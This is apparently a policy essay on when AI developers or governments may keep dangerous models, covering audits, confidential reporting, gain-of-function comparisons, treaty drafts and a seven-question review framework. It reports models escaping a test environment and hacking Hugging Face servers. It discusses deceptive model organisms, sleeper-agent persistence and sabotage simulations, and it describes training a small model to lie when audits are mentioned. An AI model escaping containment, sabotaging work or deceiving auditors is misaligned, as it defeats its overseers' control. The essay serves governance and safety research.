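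Outsiders can't tell who is right without seeing what the researchers shared and what their instructions were. The two accounts are also partly compatible, because an employee can have a duty to talk to an evaluator and still break a rule about what to share. But even if OpenAI acted properly, other employees may now tell evaluators less than the rules allow, because they can't be sure what is permitted.

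California's SB 53 would probably not have helped. It protects employees who manage serious safety risks when they report a substantial danger or a violation of the Act to the Attorney General, a federal authority or someone in the company with the power to act. METR, a private organisation, is not on that list. Legislators could add approved auditors to the list. Companies could also agree in writing, before an assessment starts, which subjects their staff may discuss. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published five weeks after the dismissals, includes a section on employee discussions in its protocols.

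### The odds of catching a false statement

The American policy on dangerous pathogens allows a panel to audit up to 25% of researchers' statements that their work is not dangerous. Suppose AI developers had to sign similar statements about their retained models, and that an audit caught 80% of the false ones, a rate nobody has measured.

An auditor catches a false statement only by selecting it (a 25% chance) and then noticing the problem (an 80% chance), so the chance of catching it is 0.25 × 0.80 = 0.20. Since each false statement has an 80% chance of escaping, the chance that five all escape is 0.8^5, or about 33%, and the chance of catching at least one is about 67%. Random audits are therefore much more likely to catch a developer that lies repeatedly than one that lies once.

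The result depends heavily on the conditions of the audit. A developer that learns in advance which statements the auditor has picked can correct only those. Even if it learns only the date, it has time to relabel jobs and close accounts. Redactions may also remove the passage that contradicts a statement. The table below assumes that advance warning halves the share of false statements an audit catches, to 40%, and that redacted files reduce it to 20%.

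| Conditions | Share audited | False statements an audit catches | Chance of catching one | Chance of catching at least one of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full files, no warning | 25% | 80% | 20% | 67% |
| Full files, advance warning | 25% | 40% | 10% | 41% |
| Redacted files, no warning | 25% | 20% | 5% | 23% |
| Full files, fewer audits | 5% | 80% | 4% | 18% |

On these assumptions, giving the auditor redacted files does nearly as much damage as cutting the number of audits by four-fifths.

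The calculation assumes each audit has an independent chance of catching a false statement, which is too optimistic if a developer repeats the same one every year. Some false statements will fool an auditor every time, for example because the relevant logs don't exist. If one in five is like this, the chance of catching a repeated statement within five years is 0.8 × (1 − 0.75^5), or about 61%, and it can't exceed 80% however many years the audits continue.

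AI regulators have an advantage over biology regulators because only a handful of companies train the most capable models, while thousands of laboratories work with pathogens. An auditor could therefore check every statement the AI companies make, which would raise the chance of catching a single lie from 20% to 80%.

The size of the penalty matters as much as the chance of being caught. A developer with a one in five chance of paying a $1 million penalty for a false statement would lose $200,000 on average, which is unlikely to deter anyone. Losing permission to use the model would be far more serious, much as losing federal funding for up to five years is for a biologist.

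### Do reports help thieves and competitors?

Companies object that detailed reports could do harm. A list of every server that holds a dangerous model would be useful to a thief, and a description of how staff removed its refusals could help someone do the same to another model. Attackers also target auditors. In March 2026, attackers stole a digital key that METR used to run public models, and in May others tried to reach its internal data through a part of its system it had exposed by mistake. METR (2026) believes the attackers got no sensitive information, but regards both incidents as near misses. Charnock and colleagues add that an evaluator who works for several companies could unintentionally carry one company's know-how to another.

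The usual answer is to give the full report to a few people in confidence and publish a summary. Auditors can read the most sensitive files in a secure room on the developer's premises, so there is no second copy to steal. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes a similar approach, in which outside evaluators see evidence the company will not publish and then publish their own conclusions.

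Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, doubts that this is enough for the largest risks. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that the science of losing control of AI is too young to have settled methods, so auditors can't verify claims about it and other researchers need to see the evidence and argue about it. This is a strong objection to keeping evidence about a model's dangers confidential, but it has much less force against a confidential inventory, because the number of people with access to a model is a definite fact that a competent auditor can check with existing methods.

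Much of an inventory could also be public. A developer would reveal very little by publishing how many people can use a model without safeguards, how many altered versions exist, and what share of computing time went to the stated purpose. Locations, total computing time and test details could stay confidential. SB 53 already lets developers redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, according to the law firm ZwillGen.

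A redacted report can also still be informative. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). METR stated that the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions it marked in the text. That report covered the risk of models acting against their developers' wishes, while the autumn assessment covered how fast Anthropic was improving its models, which is valuable information to competitors. Reports on the use of a retained model would probably fall between the two in commercial sensitivity, since a breakdown of computing time can reveal a company's research priorities.

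Confidential reporting also requires a recipient with a right to the full version. In November the chair of a House of Commons committee, Liam Byrne, asked Anthropic about the redactions in METR's assessment. On 4 December White (2026), the company's head of UK and Ireland, replied that it could not give the committee the unredacted report or the missing information. White accepted that this makes METR's work hard for others to verify, and called it "a trade-off, and one that we continue to assess". In the United States, Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, backed a proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic for what it knows. A legislature has to suspect there is something to ask for before it can use that power, but a regulator would not need to if it received the full inventory every three months.

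## When is it legitimate to keep a dangerous model?

A regulator with a complete inventory of a company's dangerous models would still have to decide which ones the company may keep. Most people who have written about this hold one of three views. Safety teams at AI companies and government evaluators want to keep dangerous models and study them, because they need to test defences against the real threat. Critics of that work would prefer that nobody made such models, because studying them creates the hazard. Advocates of open models object mainly to only a few organisations having them.

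### Keep it and study it

*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023), whose authors include Jack Clark of Anthropic, Allan Dafoe of Google DeepMind and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, argues that developers must be able to find out what harm a model can do and whether it is inclined to do it. A developer that never checks for these could sell a dangerous model without knowing it.

A model's inclinations are especially hard to study without the model itself. The UK AI Security Institute tested three Anthropic models, including an unreleased version of Claude Opus 4.5, in simulations where they worked as research assistants inside an AI company and had chances to sabotage its work. The institute would have learned little about these three from another model's good behaviour.

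Researchers can test their detectors on model organisms, which are models known to be deceptive. The Anthropic team that proposed this work in 2023, in *Model Organisms of Misalignment*, also hoped to influence governments. If the danger was real, the team thought, clear demonstrations might produce the kind of scientific consensus that led to the treaty protecting the ozone layer. If researchers tried hard to produce deceptive models and failed, that would be evidence that the problem was easier than feared.

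The proposal concedes that this work means building models "more dangerous than what would otherwise exist". Its main reassurance was that 2023's models were too weak to do serious harm, since even the best failed a test of whether they could copy themselves and keep running without human help. That reassurance no longer holds for leading models, some of which have broken out of test environments and into other organisations' systems. The team's advice to use the smallest model that can show the fault, and not to release it, has held up much better.

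### The comparison with gain-of-function research

Critics compare this work to gain-of-function research on viruses, and some people in the field accept part of the comparison. *Three types of model organism*, a post on an AI safety forum, says that "constructed" model organisms look a bit like gain-of-function research, because researchers train directly for the property they are worried about. The likeness is weaker for "natural" ones, where researchers make a realistic change to ordinary training and observe the results.

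In both fields, researchers make something harmful to learn how to stop it, and an accident could hurt people who had no say. The critics also have a point that people who consider such experiments safe are more likely to make a career of them, so researchers will tend to underestimate the risk even when they are honest.

Defenders reply that AI is different because the danger may arise even without the research. The flu virus that spread between ferrets might never have arisen in nature, whereas companies are building more capable models anyway and selling them to millions of people. If deception is likely to appear by accident in one of those products, producing it in a laboratory first adds little danger. This argument is good for faults that ordinary training might cause, but poor for faults that nobody would otherwise create, such as those of a model trained to look for ways to make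 people suffer.

A planted fault also doesn't have to be harmful. To test whether a code reviewer notices sabotage, researchers can train a model to insert a bug that deletes one file with an unusual name. This bug is as hard for the reviewer to spot as a serious one, but if the model escaped, it would delete files that almost nobody has. Virologists can sometimes use a weakened strain in a similar way.

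In the forum discussion *Is AI Gain-of-Function research a thing?*, one participant points out that biologists' definition of gain-of-function research covers particular dangerous functions and excludes, for example, a bacterium that has gained the ability to make insulin. By the same reasoning, the comparison with AI fits models tuned for the worst case, because researchers add harmful ability to a model that is already strong. It partly fits a helpful-only version of a leading model, which has lost a barrier without gaining an ability, and hardly fits a small model that lies about its instructions. The comparison therefore supports strict rules for a small share of the research and light rules for most of it.

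### What the treaty proposals would allow

Some critics want an international ban. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) is an early draft of a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development, with principles borrowed from the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) wrote a much more detailed draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that expects AI far more intelligent than people to cause human extinction if companies build it with anything like today's methods.

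MIRI's draft bans training runs of more than 10²⁴ calculations and requires approval for those above 10²². Smaller runs need no approval. For existing models, the draft bans further training above 10²³ calculations.

The treaty has wide exceptions for research on dangerous models. Its research clause restricts only work that would bring superintelligence materially closer or make the treaty harder to verify. The treaty's technical body could authorise exceptions for safety evaluations, including training runs above the ban's limit. Existing models could keep running in monitored data centres. The technical body's own officials would test newly trained models at its own facilities or at monitored ones. Member states would get access to models they had not trained only if the owner agreed.

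Most helpful-only models and model organisms would therefore be legal. Training takes roughly six calculations for each of a model's parameters (the numbers in its weights) and each token of training text. Removing the refusals from a model with 100 billion parameters, using ten million tokens of examples, would take about 6 × 10¹¹ × 10⁷ = 6 × 10¹⁸ calculations, less than a thousandth of the level at which anyone would need approval. A laboratory could even tune an existing model to help with biological weapons without triggering the treaty's training limits. This gap fits MIRI's purpose, because such a model is not a superintelligence, but critics of dangerous-capability research can't cite the draft as a ban on it.

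The clause on safety evaluations is a research exemption with no end date or upper limit. Exceptions would, however, need outside approval from the head of the technical body, and either the United States or China could veto them. These two countries lead the world in AI and have the most to gain from exceptions, but each would also have a strong reason to block the other's.

The draft handles exit better than the landmine treaty, which let Finland leave with its stock. Under the draft, a departing state would have to give 12 months' notice and, during that time, hand over or disable its large clusters of AI chips under supervision. Scher and colleagues admit that this would be hard to enforce, citing North Korea, which left the nuclear treaty and kept building weapons despite sanctions.

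American law would also make some bans harder to impose than others. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) concludes that courts would presume a scheme for classifying AI research as secret unconstitutional, because it would stop people from publishing. To overcome that presumption, the government would have to show a direct, immediate and irreparable threat. Requiring approval before a company releases a model would be easier to defend, and the First Amendment probably does not protect model weights. If this is right, the government could regulate who keeps a dangerous model more easily than it could stop someone from publishing instructions for making one.

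### Exclusive access and open models

In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a cybersecurity test and broke into Hugging Face's servers. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, called for "broad access to AI for every defender, everywhere" in a statement that OpenAI (2026) published alongside its own account of the incident.

Hugging Face's response to the attack supports Delangue's argument. The company used a Chinese model running on its own machines, according to TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI models escaped containment, hacked major AI application library* (2026). *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that AI helped the company reconstruct more than 17,000 logged events in hours instead of days. A defender with its own copy of a model does not depend on a supplier that might refuse a request or suspend an account. In this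 case one possible supplier, OpenAI, was also the source of the attack, and it gave Hugging Face access to its programme for trusted defenders only afterwards.

A broader worry is concentration of power, since a company that alone holds a very strong model "for research" can use it to pull further ahead of everyone else. Scher and colleagues share this worry and warn that one to ten people might control a superintelligence. They conclude that nobody should build one yet, while open-model advocates want to spread access as widely as possible.

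*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) objects that publishing the weights is irreversible and that licence terms are a weak substitute for control. Meta's terms prohibited military use, but people allegedly used its models for Chinese military purposes. The paper proposes tiers of release, with more openness for models that their developers have shown to be safe.

Letting more organisations hold or use a dangerous model under conditions, including competitors' security teams and universities, is a better answer to exclusive access than secrecy or full publication. The Hugging Face case shows that defenders benefit from open models, but Hugging Face used a model that was already public, so the case is not evidence that developers should publish their most dangerous ones. Monopolies on a particular ability also tend to be short. Özcan and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate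 that open models trailed the best closed ones by 5 to 22 months. This short lag makes publishing a restricted model less urgent, but it also weakens the case for restricting one indefinitely.

### What a weaker model can and cannot show

Researchers could avoid many of these disputes by using a weaker model, and they often can when studying faults in behaviour. But a weaker model is more useful for showing that a defence fails than for showing that it works. An AI lie detector that misses a lie researchers planted in a small model should not be trusted on a large one, but a detector that catches the lie might still fail on a stronger model that hides it better. The hidden behaviour in the *Sleeper Agents* experiments was most persistent in the largest models, so a study of small ones alone would have underestimated how persistent it can be.

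Researchers can narrow the gap by repeating an experiment on models of increasing size and extrapolating. *Model Organisms of Misalignment* recommends this, and also ranks experiments by how much help the model needed. Training a model to deceive shows only that deception is possible, whereas deception that emerges in normal training, or in training designed to prevent it, is much better evidence of what might happen in a product. But a planted fault may have a different cause from a natural one, and a remedy that works on the planted fault may not work on the natural one.

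Weaker models are much less useful for measuring what the strongest ones can do. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) explains that safety arguments often assume evaluators will see milder abilities before dangerous ones appear, and that testers can only infer a future model's abilities indirectly from existing models. For example, a trial with 153 participants found that AI models from mid-2025 made no significant difference to whether people completed a series of laboratory tasks. That is reassuring about those models, but it can't establish whether the much stronger models of late 2026 would make a difference.

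Testers can sometimes keep the strong model and make the task safer, for instance by using a harmless relative of a dangerous virus or a simulated power grid. CSIS argues that, after the recent escapes, tests should not perfectly reproduce advanced laboratories or military systems. Such tests will be less realistic, and the people reporting the results should state how.

### Does deletion mean anything?

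A developer gives up little by deleting a helpful-only version if it keeps the ordinary weights. Deleting the ordinary weights of a leading model is a much bigger sacrifice, but one that shrinks every year. Scher and colleagues cite research showing that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls about threefold each year. If that continues, a developer could match a model that took 10²⁵ calculations with about 10²⁴ two years later and about 4 × 10²² after five years.

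Deleting a dangerous model does more to stop thieves than to limit its developer. A thief who could have copied the file for almost nothing would instead need chips, data and skilled staff to rebuild the model, and the developer already has all three. Deletion is therefore a good security measure but weak evidence that a company has given up the ability to make the model. When permission to keep a special version ends, the terms should also forbid the company to remake it, and should cover the training examples and notes that would make this easy.

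It can also be sensible to delay deleting a model. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the unreleased prototype involved and cut off researchers' access to it. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, were helping to investigate what the models had done at the time, and deleting the prototype could have destroyed evidence. An encrypted model is nearly as safe as a deleted one if nobody can unlock it. A company could split the key with an outside body so that neither could unlock the model alone.

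### Do states have a better claim than companies?

States are responsible for defending the public, and they usually have no AI product to sell. In a democracy they also answer to courts and voters. These are good reasons to trust a government evaluator more than a company that profits from a favourable result.

However, a government might misuse an exemption to turn a research model into a weapon, rather than into a product as a company might. It can also classify the evidence, as the United States did with the Clear Vision bomblets. A national regulator can at least fine a company, but no higher authority can do much to a powerful state.

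The company also has a practical advantage in short tests, because it already holds the model. Moving the test to an outside organisation does not necessarily make it safer. OpenAI disclosed that Irregular, a company that tests its models, had misconfigured an environment and let the models reach the public internet during exercises that were supposed to be isolated.

In general, neither states nor companies have a better claim to keep a dangerous model. A government evaluator has a good claim to test a model that a company would prefer not to examine closely, but a poor claim to keep its own copy afterwards for undisclosed work. MIRI's proposal for testing by an international body would reduce both conflicts of interest, but no such body exists.

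### Seven questions to ask before keeping a model

A review board could apply these arguments to a particular model by asking seven questions.

1. Is the purpose specific? A reviewer can compare a company's conduct with "find out whether this model helps novices grow a virus", but almost any work would fit "safety research". Few people dispute this in principle. Researchers may object that they can't predict what they will want to study next, but they can apply again when they know.

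2. Is there a safer substitute? If a smaller model or a harmless task would give the same answer, the dangerous model adds risk for no benefit. This is often disputed, because a substitute is nearly always less realistic. The applicant should have to name the result that the substitute could not provide, much as the whaling court expected Japan to have studied non-lethal methods.

3. Is this the least capability and the fewest copies that will do? Each extra copy or user increases the chance of theft or misuse, and usually adds little to what testers learn. Outside researchers who want to repeat a test will dispute how few is enough, and so will open-model advocates.

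4. Can it be contained? An experiment that escapes may do the harm that it was meant to prevent. OpenAI's test environment allowed models to reach the outside only through a program for installing software, and they found an unknown flaw in it. They ran their own code on 41 Hugging Face servers and read 956 stored secrets in OpenAI's systems, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). People disagree about how much isolation is enough, partly because testers need to know a model's abilities to choose the right protection, and need to run the test to learn its abilities. They can begin with strict isolation and relax it only if the results justify doing so.

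5. Does someone without a stake approve it? People who want to do an experiment will tend to find it worthwhile. Almost everyone accepts this about other people's work, but they disagree about who is independent. Most experts on leading models work for the companies that make them or used to, and an evaluator who depends on a company for access also has something to lose. A board could combine such experts with members who have no ties to the industry, and give the second group the deciding votes.

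6. When does permission lapse? An end date makes the keeper argue for continuing, an advantage that governments gave up when they dropped the smallpox deadline. This is among the most disputed of the seven, because defence has no natural end and scientists want to repeat old experiments. Renewal can meet both needs if the keeper has to show what it did with the model during the last period.

7. Who is told? A secret exemption is hard to challenge, so a regulator should receive a full report, and the public should at least know that the model exists and what it is for. Security agencies will dispute the public part, sometimes with good reason.

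The answers should not simply add up to a score, because a worthy purpose does not make up for poor containment if an escape could kill many people. If the worst possible accident is trivial, most of the questions hardly matter. The table applies the questions to three invented cases.

| | Biology tests on a helpful-only model | Small deceptive model | State's cyber model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specific purpose? | Yes, one laboratory trial | Yes, testing lie detectors | No, only "defence" |
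| Safer substitute? | No, but the trial uses a harmless virus | This is the substitute | For some of the work |
| Least capability, fewest copies? | Yes, one copy | Yes | Unknown |
| Contained? | Probably | Hardly matters | Unknown |
| Independent approval? | Yes | Not needed | No |
| End date? | Three months | Not needed | None |
| Who is told? | Regulator in full, public in summary | Everyone | A few ministers |
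| Result | Keep until the end date | Keep and publish | Refuse as proposed |

### Three months of biology tests

A company wants to know whether its new model could help an amateur make a biological weapon. It makes a helpful-only version and recruits 120 people with no laboratory experience. Half of them use the model and half use only the internet, and both groups try to grow a harmless virus. The trial takes ten weeks and the analysis another two. The only copy of this version runs on isolated servers that the participants can reach only from the trial laboratory. An independent board has approved the plan.

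The company could have used a written test, which would have taken days, but the result would have been much less useful. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* examined eight AI companies and found that models quickly reach top scores on published biology tests, but it is unclear what this implies about the real risk. CSIS describes a study in which non-experts with a leading model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable plan for producing a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. The laboratory trial of mid-2025 models found no significant effect, so writing a good plan and carrying it out seem to be quite different skills.

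The board should let the company keep the model for the three months. It would face a harder decision if the result was inconclusive and the company asked for three more. The company could reasonably ask for time to recruit another 200 people if the first trial was too small to detect a moderate effect, but not for unspecified "further evaluation". Even then, board members could disagree about whether a slightly more precise answer was worth three more months of risk.

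Now that the model exists, refusing the test would leave the company holding it without knowing how dangerous it is. This is true even if, as someone who shares MIRI's outlook might argue, the company should never have trained a model that needed such a test.

### A small deceptive model

A university group trains a model with one billion parameters to lie about which file it has changed when a question mentions an audit, and to answer honestly otherwise. The group wants to test whether several lie detectors can detect these lies. The model is too weak to write a working computer attack or give useful advice about pathogens, so an escaped copy would do minor harm at most.

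The group should not need a board's permission or an end date to keep the model. A review would take more effort than the risk justifies, and secrecy would prevent other researchers from checking the results or trying their own detectors. The group should publish the weights with a clear label so that nobody builds a product on them by mistake.

The disagreement here is about the method, which might work just as well on a much stronger model. *Model Organisms of Misalignment* describes the Anthropic team's hope of preparing experiments so that it could push a "re-run" button for each new generation of models. Repeating this experiment on a leading model that can edit a company's software would be a new case, and the group would have to answer all seven questions. Some people would also want a review before the group published the training method. Since the method is simple and the fault is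 easy to plant, a review would probably delay honest researchers more than anyone else.

The cutoff for "small enough to be harmless" is also hard to set. A fixed limit on parameter count would be easy to apply but would soon be out of date, because small models keep getting more capable. A limit based on tested abilities would last longer, although someone would have to run the tests.

### A cyber model kept "for defence"

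A government agency has a model that can break into well-protected networks without human help. The agency intends to keep it indefinitely "for defence" and has told only a few ministers. It has used the model to find flaws in hospital and power-grid software, which is valuable work, but "defence" would cover almost anything else the agency might do with it.

A review board should refuse this request and invite a narrower one. The agency could ask to test the software of named public services for a year, using staff who have no role in attacking other countries' networks. Outside experts with security clearance could inspect the logs, and a parliamentary committee could receive the full report in confidence. For routine scanning, the agency could use a more limited tool that finds flaws and suggests repairs without carrying out attacks.

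The results would help the board decide whether to renew permission. Suppose the model found 400 flaws in a year. If the agency reported 380 of them to the software's makers, its conduct would fit a defensive purpose. If it reported 30 and kept the rest, the board should suspect it of collecting ways to attack. The board could then ask the officials to explain the gap between the stated purpose and the results, as the judges did with Japan's whaling.

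Officials would object that foreign attackers will not delete their models after a year, and that publishing details could help those attackers. These are good reasons for allowing renewals and confidential reports, but not for granting permanent permission without review. Reasonable people can disagree about how long each permission should last. A country that faces attacks every week might choose three years, while one with a history of spying on its own citizens might be wise to choose six months.

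Even if the agency follows every condition, neighbouring countries may still worry that it could use the same model to attack their hospitals and power grids. They can't inspect the logs, and the agency would struggle to prove to them that it never does this. A research exemption shouldn't cover attacks, so if the government also wants the model for that purpose, it should seek authority openly under the laws that govern its weapons.
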